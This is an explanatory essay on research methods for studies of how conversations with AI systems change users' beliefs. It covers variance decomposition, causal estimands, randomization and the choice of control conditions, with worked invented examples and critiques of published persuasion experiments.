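# Separating the model's influence from the user's in studies of human-AI conversation

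## Three sources of influence in a conversation with an AI

Studies of human-AI conversation examine how people's beliefs, attitudes and behaviour change when they talk with an AI system. In most of these studies, a person (the user) rates their agreement with a statement, for instance that the minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour, chats with the AI for perhaps ten minutes, and then rates the statement again. The belief shift is the second rating minus the first, in points on the study's scale. The model is the whole AI system as the user meets it, including its version, its settings, anything it retains from earlier chats, and its system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions an operator gives it before the conversation starts.

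Researchers study these conversations for different reasons and measure different things. In a persuasion experiment, the AI argues for a side, and researchers measure how far users move towards it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with 19 models about 707 political issues. They define the persuasive effect as the average opinion after the chat among users the AI tried to persuade, minus the average in a control group that had no persuasive chat. Belief-change studies often look for movement that such an average hides. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) separates users who change their answer from those who keep it but hold it more or less strongly, and also counts those who move away from the AI's position.

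Manipulation studies examine both the method of influence and its result. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around a person's capacity to reason. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative cues (propensity) and how far users' beliefs and behaviour change (efficacy). Across 10,101 participants, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) varies whether the assistant's concealed aim serves the user's wellbeing or the system's owner, and records the user's belief ratings.

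A count of cues describes the model's messages, but a belief shift is a change in the user, which makes it harder to attribute to the model. Someone who moves twelve points may have talked to a very persuasive model, may have held the opinion so loosely that almost anyone could have changed it, or may have asked exactly the questions that drew out the model's best arguments. Some people also give a different number the second time they are asked, even with no conversation in between.

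Users bring their own habits to a chat. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models, scored how people behaved and found little variation across models. Average self-disclosure, for example, ranged only from 2.48 to 2.63. The study takes this as confirmation that user behaviour depends largely on the person. That slightly overstates the case, because the same score ranged from 1.80 to 2.88 across kinds of conversation, so the setting also affected it. The scores also describe how people write, not how much they shift. Still, a researcher who attributes every shift to the model is making an assumption that needs evidence.

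### One equation and four conversations

The usual way to keep the sources apart is to write each belief shift as a sum:

**shift = grand mean + user effect + model effect + interaction effect + noise**

The grand mean is the average shift over all the users and models in the study. A user effect is how much more or less than this a particular user tends to move, whichever model they talk to. A model effect is how much more or less a particular model moves people than the average model in the study does. The interaction effect is what a particular user and model produce together beyond the sum of their separate effects. Noise is everything that would differ if the same user and model had the conversation again from scratch, such as a distracted moment or a different choice of words by the model.

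Take two invented users, Ana and Ben, and two invented models, P and Q. Suppose, impossibly, that each user could talk with each model many times over with no memory of the previous chat, so that the noise averages out. These are the true shifts:

| | Model P | Model Q | User's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Model's average | 9 | 3 | 6 |

The grand mean is 6. Ana averages 8 and Ben averages 4, so their user effects are +2 and −2. P averages 9 and Q averages 3, so the model effects are +3 and −3. If user and model effects simply added, Ana would move 6 + 2 + 3 = 11 points with P. The actual figure in the table is 12, so that pairing has an interaction effect of +1. The same calculation predicts 5 for Ana with Q, 7 for Ben with P, and 1 for Ben with Q. The actual figures are 4, 6, and 2, so the interaction effects are −1, −1, and +1. Because of these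 small interactions, switching from Q to P adds 8 points with Ana but only 4 with Ben.

A researcher in a real study never observes this whole table. Suppose Ana chooses P and Ben chooses Q, as people do outside a laboratory. The researcher observes shifts of 12 and 2, a gap of 10. Six of those points come from the models (+3 against −3) and four from the users (+2 against −2), while the two interactions are both +1 and cancel. But the researcher can't work out this split from the two shifts. They would be the same if Ana moved 12 points and Ben 2 with any model, so that the gap came entirely from the users, or if everyone moved 12 points with P and 2 with Q, so that it came entirely from the models. A larger sample doesn't help, because a thousand people like Ana choosing P and a thousand like Ben choosing Q would leave the same ambiguity.

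If they choose the other way round, Ben moves 6 with P and Ana moves 4 with Q, so P leads by only 2. The true average difference between the models is 6, but the observed difference is either 10 or 2, depending on which user chose which model.

Randomization takes the choice of model away from the users. If a coin decides who gets which model, the two arrangements are equally likely, and the expected gap is (10 + 2) / 2 = 6, the correct value. With only two users, any single toss still gives an estimate that is off by 4 points. With thousands, each model gets roughly equal proportions of Anas and Bens, and the error becomes small. Users still affect the results, but no longer to one model's advantage. The researcher can then estimate the effect of assigning people to a model. This effect includes whatever the model leads people to type, since both sides shape the conversation. *What Is the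 Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) stresses that a conversation is joint work, and *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) points out that users adapt what they ask to the answers they get.

Partial randomization solves only part of the problem. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) assigned models at random in the second experiment of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, but the user's own opinion determined which side the model argued. Opponents of a policy met a chatbot that argued for it, and supporters met one that argued against it. Every model was far more persuasive when arguing for a policy. On a yes-or-no measure of agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of about 26 percentage points when arguing for and 12 when arguing against, and Grok 4 had about 17 and 8. The models may be better advocates for these policies, or the policies'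 opponents may be easier to persuade. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Comparisons between models arguing the same side avoid this problem because the models were assigned at random.

### How far people move, and why they differ

Two questions about influence sound alike but have quite different answers. One is how much a model changes people on average. This is a causal contrast between what happened to users who talked with the model and what would have happened to them otherwise. The grand mean of 6 is not enough to answer it. If comparable users who never discussed the issue drift 2 points between ratings, the average conversation added only 4.

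The other question is how much of the variation between conversations comes from users, from models and from particular pairings of the two. A variance decomposition answers this by splitting up the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. In the table, the four distances are 6, −2, 0 and −4, their squares are 36, 4, 0 and 16, and the average of the squares is 14. The same calculation for each kind of effect gives variance components of 4 for users, 9 for models and 1 for interactions, which add up to 14. Models therefore account for 64% of the variance, users for 29% and pairings for 7%. In real data, noise also accounts for some of the variance, often a large share.

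The average shift and the models' share of the variance can change independently. Adding ten points to every cell raises the average shift from 6 to 16 but leaves all three variance components unchanged. If Q were instead identical to P, Ana would move 12 points with either model and Ben would move 6. The average would rise from 6 to 9, but the models' share of the variance would be zero. Talking with these models would then move people a long way, but which model they talked to would make no difference.

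Estimating the components from real data requires a decision about what each effect stands for. A fixed effect belongs to a specific item that the researcher cares about by name, as when a study asks how GPT-5 compares with Grok 4. A random effect treats the items in the study as a sample from a larger population. Kenny, in *Mathematics of the SRM*, a guide to a method for studying pairs of people, explains that the interest then lies in the variance of the effects across the population and not in the level of any one of them. Users are nearly always random in this sense, since nobody runs a study to learn about Ana. Models can be either. When all the effects are random and independent of one another, the total variance is simply the sum of the components:

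**variance of shifts = user variance + model variance + interaction variance + noise variance**

Human persuaders are a real example of a large average effect with little spread around it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had several classes of people, from random online workers to champion debaters, try to change users' minds by text. The class averages ran from 4.7 to 9.7 points above a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political. The analysis treated class as a fixed effect and gave each persuader and each user a random intercept, which is a personal deviation from the average. Pooled over the classes, the standard deviation between persuaders of the same class was only about 0.7 points. If persuaders follow a bell curve, roughly 95% of them are within 1.5 points of their class average.

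That figure deserves some caution. The random online workers held only about eight conversations each, which is little evidence about any one person. For the debaters, the model estimated no spread at all, so the researchers used the pooled 0.7 instead. The zero estimate means that the debaters' results varied no more than noise would produce, which can happen even if some debaters are better than others. Even so, a persuader's class predicted a difference of several points, and knowing the individual as well added very little.

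AI models show something similar. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, on university tuition for illegal immigrants, conversations with four models raised support for the policy by 18.8 to 22.4 percentage points. The variance among those four effects, written as proportions, is about 0.0002, and part of that is sampling error. A yes-or-no answer has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who say yes, so the variance is 0.25 when opinion is evenly split. Even if only one user in twenty had agreed with the policy, differences between the models would have explained less than half a percent of the variance in answers.

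The choice of model can matter even with a share that small. The gap between the strongest and the weakest model is 3.6 percentage points, which would be about 36,000 people over a million conversations. A campaign manager should not ignore that difference, though someone trying to predict what a single user will say safely can.

The models' influence looks even more similar when the AI isn't arguing for a side. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to six models, which mostly acted as discussion partners on policy questions. Views shifted relative to a control group that chatted about travel, and the study found no overall significant differences between the models, even though users rated some as clearly more accurate and enjoyable than others. This is weaker evidence of similar influence than it sounds, because the researchers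 tested each of 12 topics separately. With a quarter of the users in the control group, that leaves around 43 people for each combination of model and topic, which is enough to detect a big difference but could easily miss one of a few points.

### What a share of variance leaves out

The equation measures how far a user, a model and their pairing depart from averages. It doesn't divide credit between them, so the models' 64% component doesn't mean that 64% of what happened was their doing. The geneticist Richard Lewontin objected to that reading in 1974, when researchers were using the same equation to apportion human traits between genes and environments. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a reprint of his article, gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks measures his contribution fairly. If one mixes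 the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick is absurd. Ana's 12 points with P are like the second case, because there is no sensible way to say how many were Ana's and how many were P's.

Those averages depend on which users and models are in the study. When the twin of P replaced Q, Ana's user effect went from +2 to +3, though Ana had not changed. The model effects likewise depend on the users. P leads Q by 8 points among people like Ana and by 4 among people like Ben, so a study with nine Anas for every Ben would find an average lead of 7.6. Lewontin calls such an analysis local because it describes one population at one time. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, argues that analysis of variance is a poor measure of which factor is responsible for more of the variation in a population. The paper starts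 from the common view that this question can make sense even though assigning credit in a single case does not.

A factor that accounts for a small share of the variation can still have a large effect when it changes. Lewontin notes that even when genes account for all the variation in a trait, a simple change of environment can alter the trait completely. Similarly, if the models in a study all persuade about equally well, the model component will be near zero, but this doesn't show how well a new model, or an old one with new settings, would persuade. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited their AI persuaders to the message length and typing speed of human debaters, the effect on users fell by 4.2 points.

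## Stating which effect the study should measure

A researcher who reports "the effect of talking with an AI" may mean the effect of sending people to a particular chatbot, of its first message, of an argument it made halfway through, or of the entire exchange. These effects can differ in size, and an experiment that measures one often can't measure the others. In *What Is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) ask researchers to state the estimand of every quantitative study, which is the exact quantity they want to estimate, in terms that make sense without any statistical model. This is fairly easy for a study of a leaflet, since everyone who gets it reads the same words, but harder for a study of conversations, because the user writes about half of the messages.

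Fresh and Shin illustrate the consequence with an imagined study of whether uncivil political conversation changes what people think of democratic institutions. The researcher randomly assigns each participant to a civil or an uncivil chatbot. Two participants assigned to the uncivil chatbot, a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll, have very different conversations, even though the chatbot opens both in the same way. The therapist calms things down and the chatbot follows, so an outsider reading the transcript would find little incivility in it. The troll replies with an insult, and the exchange gets steadily nastier.

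*Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) cites research showing that language models adapt their replies to how polite the user is. Users also differ in how they treat chatbots. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users who had posted toxic comments to talk with chatbots designed to make them reconsider. Of the 553 conversations, 21% included some hostility and 21% included some self-reflection. Some people cursed at the bot or tried to trick it into ignoring its instructions, while others wrote about being lonely and hurt by strangers online.

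Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose half the participants are like the therapist and half are like the troll. On a 100-point scale of trust in democratic institutions, the therapists start at 70 and the trolls at 40. A calm conversation changes nothing, and a hostile one costs anybody 10 points, but only trolls who get the uncivil chatbot end up in a hostile one. These are the ratings afterwards:

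| | Civil chatbot | Uncivil chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 70 (calm) | 70 (calm) |
| Trolls | 40 (calm) | 30 (hostile) |
| Average | 55 | 50 |

The uncivil chatbot lowers average trust by 5 points, which is the relevant effect for a platform considering installing it for people like these. A hostile conversation lowers trust by 10 points. Comparing the hostile conversations with the calm ones in the uncivil group would overstate that effect, because the gap is 40 points and the trolls and therapists already differed by 30 before the study began.

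Subtracting each person's first rating would remove those 30 points but wouldn't solve the problem in general. If trolls also lost 5 points in any political conversation, even a calm one, their shift after a hostile one would be −15, compared with 0 for the therapists. The researcher would attribute the extra 5 points to hostility when they were a user effect.

The 5-point drop in the original example also depends on the users. It is the average of a 10-point drop among the trolls and no change among the therapists, who talked the chatbot out of being uncivil. As with Ana and Ben, a different mix of users would change the average. An assignment effect is therefore useful for predicting what would happen if the system were deployed among similar people, but it is a poor measure of the effect of what the system said.

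### Five effects and what each one requires

Fresh and Shin give each part of the process a symbol:

- **Z** is the condition that the researcher assigns, such as the uncivil chatbot.
- **π** is the policy, the rule that produces the model's replies. It includes the system prompt, the model version and settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words.
- **A₀** is the model's opening message, and **Aₜ** and **Rₜ** are the model's and the user's messages at turn t.
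- **Hₜ** is the history, meaning everything that the two have written before the model produces Aₜ.
- **C** is the realized conversation, the full sequence A₀, R₁, A₁, R₂ and so on to the end.
- **U** stands for the user's own traits, such as hostility or curiosity, which the researcher may not have measured.
- **Y** is the outcome, measured after the conversation.

At each turn, the policy takes the history and produces either one fixed reply or a random draw from many possible replies. The same policy can therefore lead to different conversations even with the same user. Y(z) is the outcome that a user would have under condition z. Every user has one such potential outcome for each condition, but the researcher only ever observes one of them. With E for the average over users, the main estimands are:

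| Effect of | Question | Formula | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | What if people get condition z instead of z′? | E[Y(z) − Y(z′)] | The four standard assumptions below |
| Opening message | What if the conversation starts with a₀ instead of a₀′? | E[Y(a₀) − Y(a₀′)] | The same four, for opening messages |
| Policy | What if one system runs the conversation instead of another? | E[Y(π) − Y(π′)] | The same four, for policies, plus a policy that stays stable |
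| Later message | From this point on, what if the model says a instead of a′? | E[Y(h, a) − Y(h, a′)], among users with history h | Sequential ignorability, consistency and positivity |
| Whole conversation | What if people have conversation c instead of c′? | E[Y(c) − Y(c′)] | Conversations as good as random across users |

The four standard assumptions are easiest to see for the effect of assignment. The condition must be well defined, so that "the uncivil chatbot" means one thing (consistency). One user's condition must not affect another user's outcome (no interference). Who gets which condition must be unrelated to how people would respond to it (ignorability), and each condition must have some chance of being assigned (positivity). Randomization secures ignorability, and it also secures positivity if every condition has some chance of being assigned. The difference between the groups'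 average outcomes then estimates the assignment effect, whatever the users type.

The Reddit experiment shows how easily a comparison can lose that protection. Foote and colleagues ran it in two waves and redesigned the bots between waves to be more casual and less focused on the removed comment. Hostile conversations fell from 29% to 11% and reflective ones rose from 12% to 34%, which the researchers credit to the new approach. But they had also softened the invitation, and the share of people who accepted it dropped from about 20% to about 9%, so the second wave may have attracted different people. Comparing conditions within a wave avoids this problem.

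To estimate the effect of an opening message, the researcher has to choose the message and have the model send it before the user writes anything. If the user writes first, the model's first message is already a reply. Prompting the model to "be uncivil" doesn't keep the opening message the same across users, because the model may word it differently for each person.

A policy effect is the effect of using one whole system instead of another. Differences between model effects are policy effects. When a researcher changes both the system prompt and a scripted opening line, the experiment measures their combined effect. Even if the researcher changes only the prompt, the result combines the effects of everything the prompt changes. A prompt for civility might also make the model sound more expert and keep people talking for longer, so a positive effect wouldn't show that civility was responsible.

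Users also partly decide how much conversation they have with the model. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could leave after two turns or continue for up to ten, and they averaged seven. The measured persuasive effect covers all of these conversations at the lengths people chose. This effect suits a question about deployment if people elsewhere would stay about as long as these paid participants did.

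### Why randomization doesn't reach the later messages

Suppose a researcher wants to measure the effect of one insult in the chatbot's fourth message. The researcher randomly assigned a chatbot to each user, but did not randomly assign who would receive the insult. A user's traits affect what they write, which becomes part of the conversation history and affects what the model says next. The same traits also affect the outcome. Fresh and Shin call the result selection bias from endogenous histories, meaning histories that the users helped to produce.

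Fixed texts don't have this problem. *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which about 4,000 people each read a short text on the Hong Kong protests and rated how much they agreed that the United States should support the protesters. The original researchers had assembled the texts at random, with more than 500,000 combinations possible. Randomizing the whole text also makes each sentence as good as random, given the sentences before it, because a reader can't change what comes next.

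A researcher could switch to fixed texts for that reason, but this would change which effect the study measures. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive in conversation than when people read a 200-word message it had written. A study using fixed texts would miss whatever produces that extra persuasion.

The obvious remedy for a real conversation is to compare users who had the same history h but received different next messages, a and a′. Fresh and Shin show that the observed difference between them equals the causal effect plus this bias:

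**bias = [mean Y(h, a) among users who received a − mean Y(h, a) among all users with history h] − [the same difference for a′]**

The bias disappears if, among people with the same conversation history, those who did not receive a would have responded to it in the same way as those who did, and likewise for a′. Sequential ignorability is the assumption that this holds at every turn, as it would if each message were chosen at random given the history.

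Fresh and Shin doubt that this usually holds, because a transcript may not capture how engaged or resistant a user is. Their doubt is too strong for the common kind of study in which the model receives only the transcript. In those studies, a user's traits can influence the model's message only through the transcript, so two users with identical transcripts get replies drawn from the same distribution, however different they are.

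*Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Hernán and Robins, uses HIV treatment to make the general point. A researcher can estimate the effect of treatment from patient records if doctors decide each month whether to treat a patient using only the immune cell counts and past treatments in those records. The researcher can't do this if doctors also respond to unrecorded signs of illness, and can't tell from the data whether they did. Someone who builds a chatbot is better placed because they can list everything that goes into it.

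The assumption fails when the model knows more about the user than the researcher does. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) notes that Google's Gemini can draw on a user's web search history, and that the Meta AI app tailors its answers with data from Facebook and Instagram. Two people might type the same doubts about an election after one of them has spent weeks reading about stolen votes. The assistant might answer that person more cautiously, and that person might also be harder to convince. The cautious answer would then look ineffective because of who received it. If the researcher has the extra information, it can count as part of the history. In some conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model the user's initial rating and written reasons for it, and they kept both on record.

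Even with a complete record, the study needs positivity, which here means that each message being compared had some chance of following the given history. Foote and colleagues read 150 of their conversations closely and found that the bots never answered in anger, even when users insulted them. Those conversations can't show what an angry reply would have done. In the extreme case, a policy always gives the same reply to the same history, so there is never an alternative to compare.

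Free text creates a practical version of the same problem. Even if users had only ten different things to say at each turn, seven turns would allow ten million possible sequences of user messages, about 130 for every participant in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Almost every real history is unique, so researchers can hardly ever find a second user with the same history and a different next message.

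Researchers then tend to group histories by a summary such as "mildly hostile", which reintroduces selection bias. Within that group, trolls will still have written nastier things than therapists, and the model will have responded to the difference. For a model that receives only the transcript, the doubts of Fresh and Shin apply to this grouping step. In practice, researchers can either defend the summary or randomize the later message itself.

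Consistency for a later message requires that the same message after the same history be the same treatment. Fresh and Shin give the example of a chatbot that writes, "I understand your concern about democratic institutions." This sounds sincere after a long and respectful exchange but patronizing or sarcastic after several dismissive replies. These are separate cases in the formula for a later message because their histories differ. A researcher who labels both messages "empathetic" and pools them is combining two different treatments.

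*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) studies how a model's earlier replies affect its later behaviour by replaying saved chats with one reply changed and the user's messages left as they were. The paper says this doesn't estimate what happens when a changed reply also changes what the user says next. That omission is serious for studies of belief change. If the chatbot's insult provokes the troll, a replay that keeps the troll's original answers leaves out much of the insult's effect.

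The effect of the whole conversation needs the most demanding assumption of the five: that the conversation people have is unrelated to how they would respond to each possible one. The therapist and the troll show why this is hard to believe, and the Reddit results give further reason to doubt it. Many users told the bots that they regretted their behaviour or wanted to change. Yet Foote and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in toxic behaviour over the following month between any group that chatted and the control group. They also found that people with a more hostile past were less likely to have positive conversations. If the reflective users had behaved better than the hostile ones that month, it could have been partly because they were milder to begin with.

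### When the policy changes during the study

The effect of a policy is meaningful only if the policy stays the same throughout the study. Fresh and Shin make this a separate assumption. The policy a user gets must determine how the conversation unfolds, and other users or earlier conversations must not alter that policy.

A software update can change the treatment during a study, sometimes without the researcher noticing. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o, one from August 2024 and one from March 2025. The older version moved users 8.62 points and the newer one 11.76. That gap is wider than the one between GPT-4.5 (10.51) and Grok 3 (9.05). A study that ran across such an update and reported "the effect of GPT-4o" would average two treatments, in proportions that depended on when people took part.

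In the study by Foote and colleagues, early participants talked with GPT-3.5 and later ones with GPT-4. The analysis includes a term for the model, which allows average outcomes, but not the effect of chatting, to differ between the two periods. Each estimate may therefore blend the effects of two chatbots.

Memory can also break the assumption. If a chatbot learns from one participant that a certain argument works on people who distrust elections, and then uses it on the next, the second person's outcome depends on who came before. The chatbot changes during the study, and the order in which people arrive becomes part of the treatment. This spillover doesn't occur if the chatbot draws only on its memory of the individual user. But two people in the same condition may get assistants that behave differently because of what each person did before the study, which makes a user's past hard to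 separate from the model's behaviour.

Researchers can prevent most of this by fixing a dated version of the model, turning off memory and starting every conversation afresh. They can also save the full input behind every reply, including any stored information about the user. If an update is unavoidable, they can recruit for all conditions at the same time so that it at least affects them together. When researchers want to study memory itself, the definition of the policy should include it, along with the amount of prior use.

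### Rewriting a claim about arguments

Suppose someone cites the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues to claim that "the AI's arguments changed minds". Five steps turn this into a claim that the experiments' design can support.

1. **Find what chance decided.** In each persuasive conversation, it decided which of eight persuasion prompts the model got. One told the model to provide facts and evidence, and a basic one told it only to be as persuasive as it could. The arguments came later, partly in response to the user.
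2. **Name the alternative.** Compared with no persuasive conversation, the claim is about talking with a persuasive AI at all. Compared with the basic prompt, it is about the instruction to use facts.
3. **Say whose minds changed and how the study measured it.** Here the outcome is the average agreement of British crowd-workers just after the chat. "Changed minds" suggests that people switched sides, but an average can rise by 2 points because everyone moved by 2 or because one person in ten moved by 20.
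4. **List what was free to vary.** Users chose what to write and when to stop, so the effect includes those choices.
5. **Replace the cause in the claim with the thing that was randomized.** If the claim really has to be about arguments, the study needs a different design.

Users moved by 10.60 points when the model was told to use facts and evidence, and by 8.34 points when it was told only to be persuasive. The claim then becomes that, among British crowd-workers who could stop after two to ten turns, telling the model to use facts and evidence, rather than only to be persuasive, raised average agreement with its side by about 2.3 points immediately after the conversation.

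Hackenburg and colleagues go further and conclude that their methods persuaded people by exploiting the models' ability to find and use information quickly. Prompts that led to more checkable claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. The correlation was 0.76, but with only eight prompts its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. Differences between users are unlikely to explain the correlation, because users were randomly assigned to prompts. But a prompt that produces more claims may also make the model sound more confident or write longer messages. To show that the claims themselves changed minds, a study would have to vary the claims while holding confidence and length constant.

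## Choosing control conditions

Every claim about the effect of a conversation names an alternative, and the control condition is a group of users who experience that alternative. Take an invented study that randomly assigns users to three groups. The first chats with a model that argues for a policy, the second chats with the same model about holidays, and the third reads a text that makes the same case for the policy. Average agreement with the policy rises by 9 points in the first group, 3 in the second and 7 in the third. Different claims may cite different numbers:

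| Claim | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Users agreed more after the persuasive chat than before it | 9 | 9 |
| The persuasive chat raised agreement more than an off-topic chat did | 9 − 3 | 6 |
| The persuasive chat raised agreement more than the text did | 9 − 7 | 2 |
| The text raised agreement more than an off-topic chat did | 7 − 3 | 4 |
| The AI's arguing had an effect beyond getting people to think about the policy | Needs a neutral chat about the policy | None |
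| The AI persuaded people better than a human would have | Needs human persuaders | None |

A headline that "AI shifts opinions by 9 points" should therefore give the figure as 6. Attributing 4 of those points to the arguments and 2 to the back-and-forth is valid only if the text and the chat contained the same arguments and chatting about holidays has no effect by itself. The second condition is needed because the people who read the text had no chat at all. If a group with no chat would have moved 2 points instead of 3, the text added 5 points, not 4.

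### Changes that need no persuasion

A study that reports only the change from before to after credits the conversation with everything that happens between the two ratings. One such thing is regression to the mean. Ratings contain some chance, so a person who would usually answer 70 might answer 80 on a particular day. Researchers who recruit people with high ratings will catch many of them on a high day, and their second ratings will tend to be lower. If the two ratings have the same average and spread across the population, then without any treatment:

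**expected second rating = average + r × (first rating − average)**

If the average rating is 60 and the correlation r between the two ratings is 0.8, people who start at 85 will average 60 + 0.8 × 25 = 80 the second time, a fall of 5 points even without a conversation.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue against beliefs that users held with at least 50% confidence. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other poorly supported beliefs. Every user talked with a debunking model, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall would have happened anyway. A similar experiment, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), included a neutral control group. That group's confidence in a Covid-19 conspiracy theory rose by 0.8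 points, which suggests that very little of the fall would have happened without the debunking.

The problem is worse when the treatment pushes ratings in the direction they would move by chance. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot tried to lower immorality ratings that started above the midpoint of the scale and raise those that started below it. If average ratings lie near the midpoint, regression to the mean alone would look like success. The 53 participants also had non-moral chats with a neutral chatbot. These chats are a suitable control if the researchers measure drift towards the midpoint in the same way for both chatbots.

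Exclusions can create the same bias. In the second experiment in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), Americans chatted with an AI, chatted with a human, or read a text, each meant to move them to the middle of a seven-point scale on immigration. Walter excluded anyone who initially chose the midpoint. The sample therefore includes moderates who strayed from the midpoint by chance and then went back, but not people who landed on it by chance and then left. Opinions would look a little less polarized afterwards even if none of the treatments worked. Walter's conclusion that all three reduced polarization needs an untreated group for support, and the change after human chats wasn't statistically significant. The finding that the three didn't differ significantly is safer, because the exclusion applied to all of them.

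Asking a question twice can also change the answer. Some people repeat their first answer to seem consistent, while others think again. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants in the advice groups stated a non-binding preference, talked with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, and then decided. The no-advice group decided straight away. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, with no significant differences. Because only the advice groups stated a preference first, comparing them with the no-advice group mixes the effect of doing so with the effect of advice, and the two could have offset each other. Asking half of the no-advice group for an initial preference could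 have separated these effects.

Explaining a view may affect it more than rating it does. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), users wrote out why they believed a conspiracy theory, and the researchers passed this to the model as the user's opening message. Writing down reasons might entrench a belief or expose how weak the reasons are. If the control group also writes down its reasons, the comparison removes that effect, but not the effect of defending those reasons for several more turns, which only users in the persuasive chat have to do.

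Users may also guess what the study is for and give the answer they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. An off-topic chat is a poor control for this, because someone who has spent ten minutes hearing the case for a policy can guess the purpose much more easily than someone who has been discussing holidays. Asking people directly whether they changed makes the purpose even more obvious. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026), 79% of chatbot users reported that an issue had become more important to them, compared with 29% of people who read an essay and 14% who played a game. Nobody in any group reported a decrease. The shares reporting a stronger intention to act were much closer, at 29%, 29% and 21% respectively.

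Walter used a better check in the first experiment, on American support for Ukraine. About a month later, Walter invited the same people to a survey disguised as unrelated, with a different researcher name, a new design and extra questions. About 70% took part, and the chatbot's effect was still significant. People who don't recognize a survey have little reason to please the person who ran the earlier one. Maier and colleagues instead made it costly to please the researcher, since the winner's decision determined how real money was split.

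### Off-topic and neutral chats

An untreated group controls for drift between ratings, but not for the experience of talking with an AI. An active control adds that experience by having users chat with an AI about something unrelated. Hackenburg and colleagues, for instance, compared both their human and AI persuaders with the same non-political ChatGPT-4o chat. The difference from such a control still combines the effect of thinking about the issue with the effect of hearing someone argue about it.

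Walter argues that a control chat should cover the same issue, so that both groups think about it. In the Ukraine experiment, 811 Americans could talk with GPT-4o for six minutes. One version argued for keeping support at its current level, which was the middle option on a seven-point scale. The control version discussed the issue without trying to change opinions. The persuasive version moved people 0.39 points closer to the middle, relative to the control.

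But the control chatbot wasn't really neutral. It was prompted to make users feel validated and leave "with stronger confidence in their chosen stance", which encouraged them to keep views they might have softened after a balanced discussion. The 0.39 points are therefore the difference between a chatbot that moved people toward the middle and one that tried to keep them where they were. That difference may be larger than the effect of the persuasive chatbot alone. A more neutral control would ask users what they think and why, without offering praise, opinions or new facts.

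Even that kind of conversation can change minds, as chats with discussion partners did in the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues. Researchers can measure the size of this effect by using both controls. If a neutral chat about the policy moved users by 5 points in the invented study, discussing the policy would have moved them 2 points more than discussing holidays, and arguing for it would have added another 4.

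### Fixed texts and other people's transcripts

In principle, a fixed-text control delivers the same message without the exchange. Walter sensibly gave the AI, the human persuaders and the readers the same set of arguments. But the AI and the humans could still choose among the arguments and add to them, so users didn't necessarily receive the same content. Conversations and fixed texts also often differ in length. In the 19-model experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o was more persuasive in conversation than in its own 200-word messages, perhaps partly because it said more.

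The interface can also differ between conditions. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how AI affects people's values, avoids this by showing live conversations and fixed text in nearly the same window, with the same "AI assistant" heading and "Thinking partner" subtitle. Only the live users have a box to type in. This removes the effects of the label and the look of the page from the comparison, but the two groups still read different words. Everyone in the fixed-text group who considers a particular dilemma reads the same AI-written response, while live users get responses to their own messages.

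Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, crossed the type of partner with the type of exchange. They assigned 200 Hebrew speakers to a human or a GPT-4-based bot, and either to a live discussion on Telegram or to paragraphs that the partner had written in advance. Each person answered five yes-or-no policy questions before and after. These are the shares of answers that changed:

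| | Live discussion | Fixed paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Bot | 19.2% | 18.4% |
| Human | 23.6% | 21.2% |

None of the differences was significant, but the sample is too small to support Havin and Kleinman's conclusion that neither the partner nor the format made a meaningful difference. Each cell has 50 people and 250 answers. Even if all 250 answers were independent, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two cells would be about 7 percentage points, so the study could miss an effect as large as many in this field.

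The study also has no group that simply answered the questions twice, so the 18% to 24% isn't a rate of persuasion, because people who were unsure might have switched anyway. The researchers drew the bot's opinions at random, which partly makes up for this because chance decided whether it agreed with a user. Users changed their answers more often when the bot disagreed, particularly in live discussions, which is good evidence that its position mattered. Among people who read the bot's paragraphs, however, agreement didn't reliably keep answers the same, as one would expect if many of those answers were unstable.

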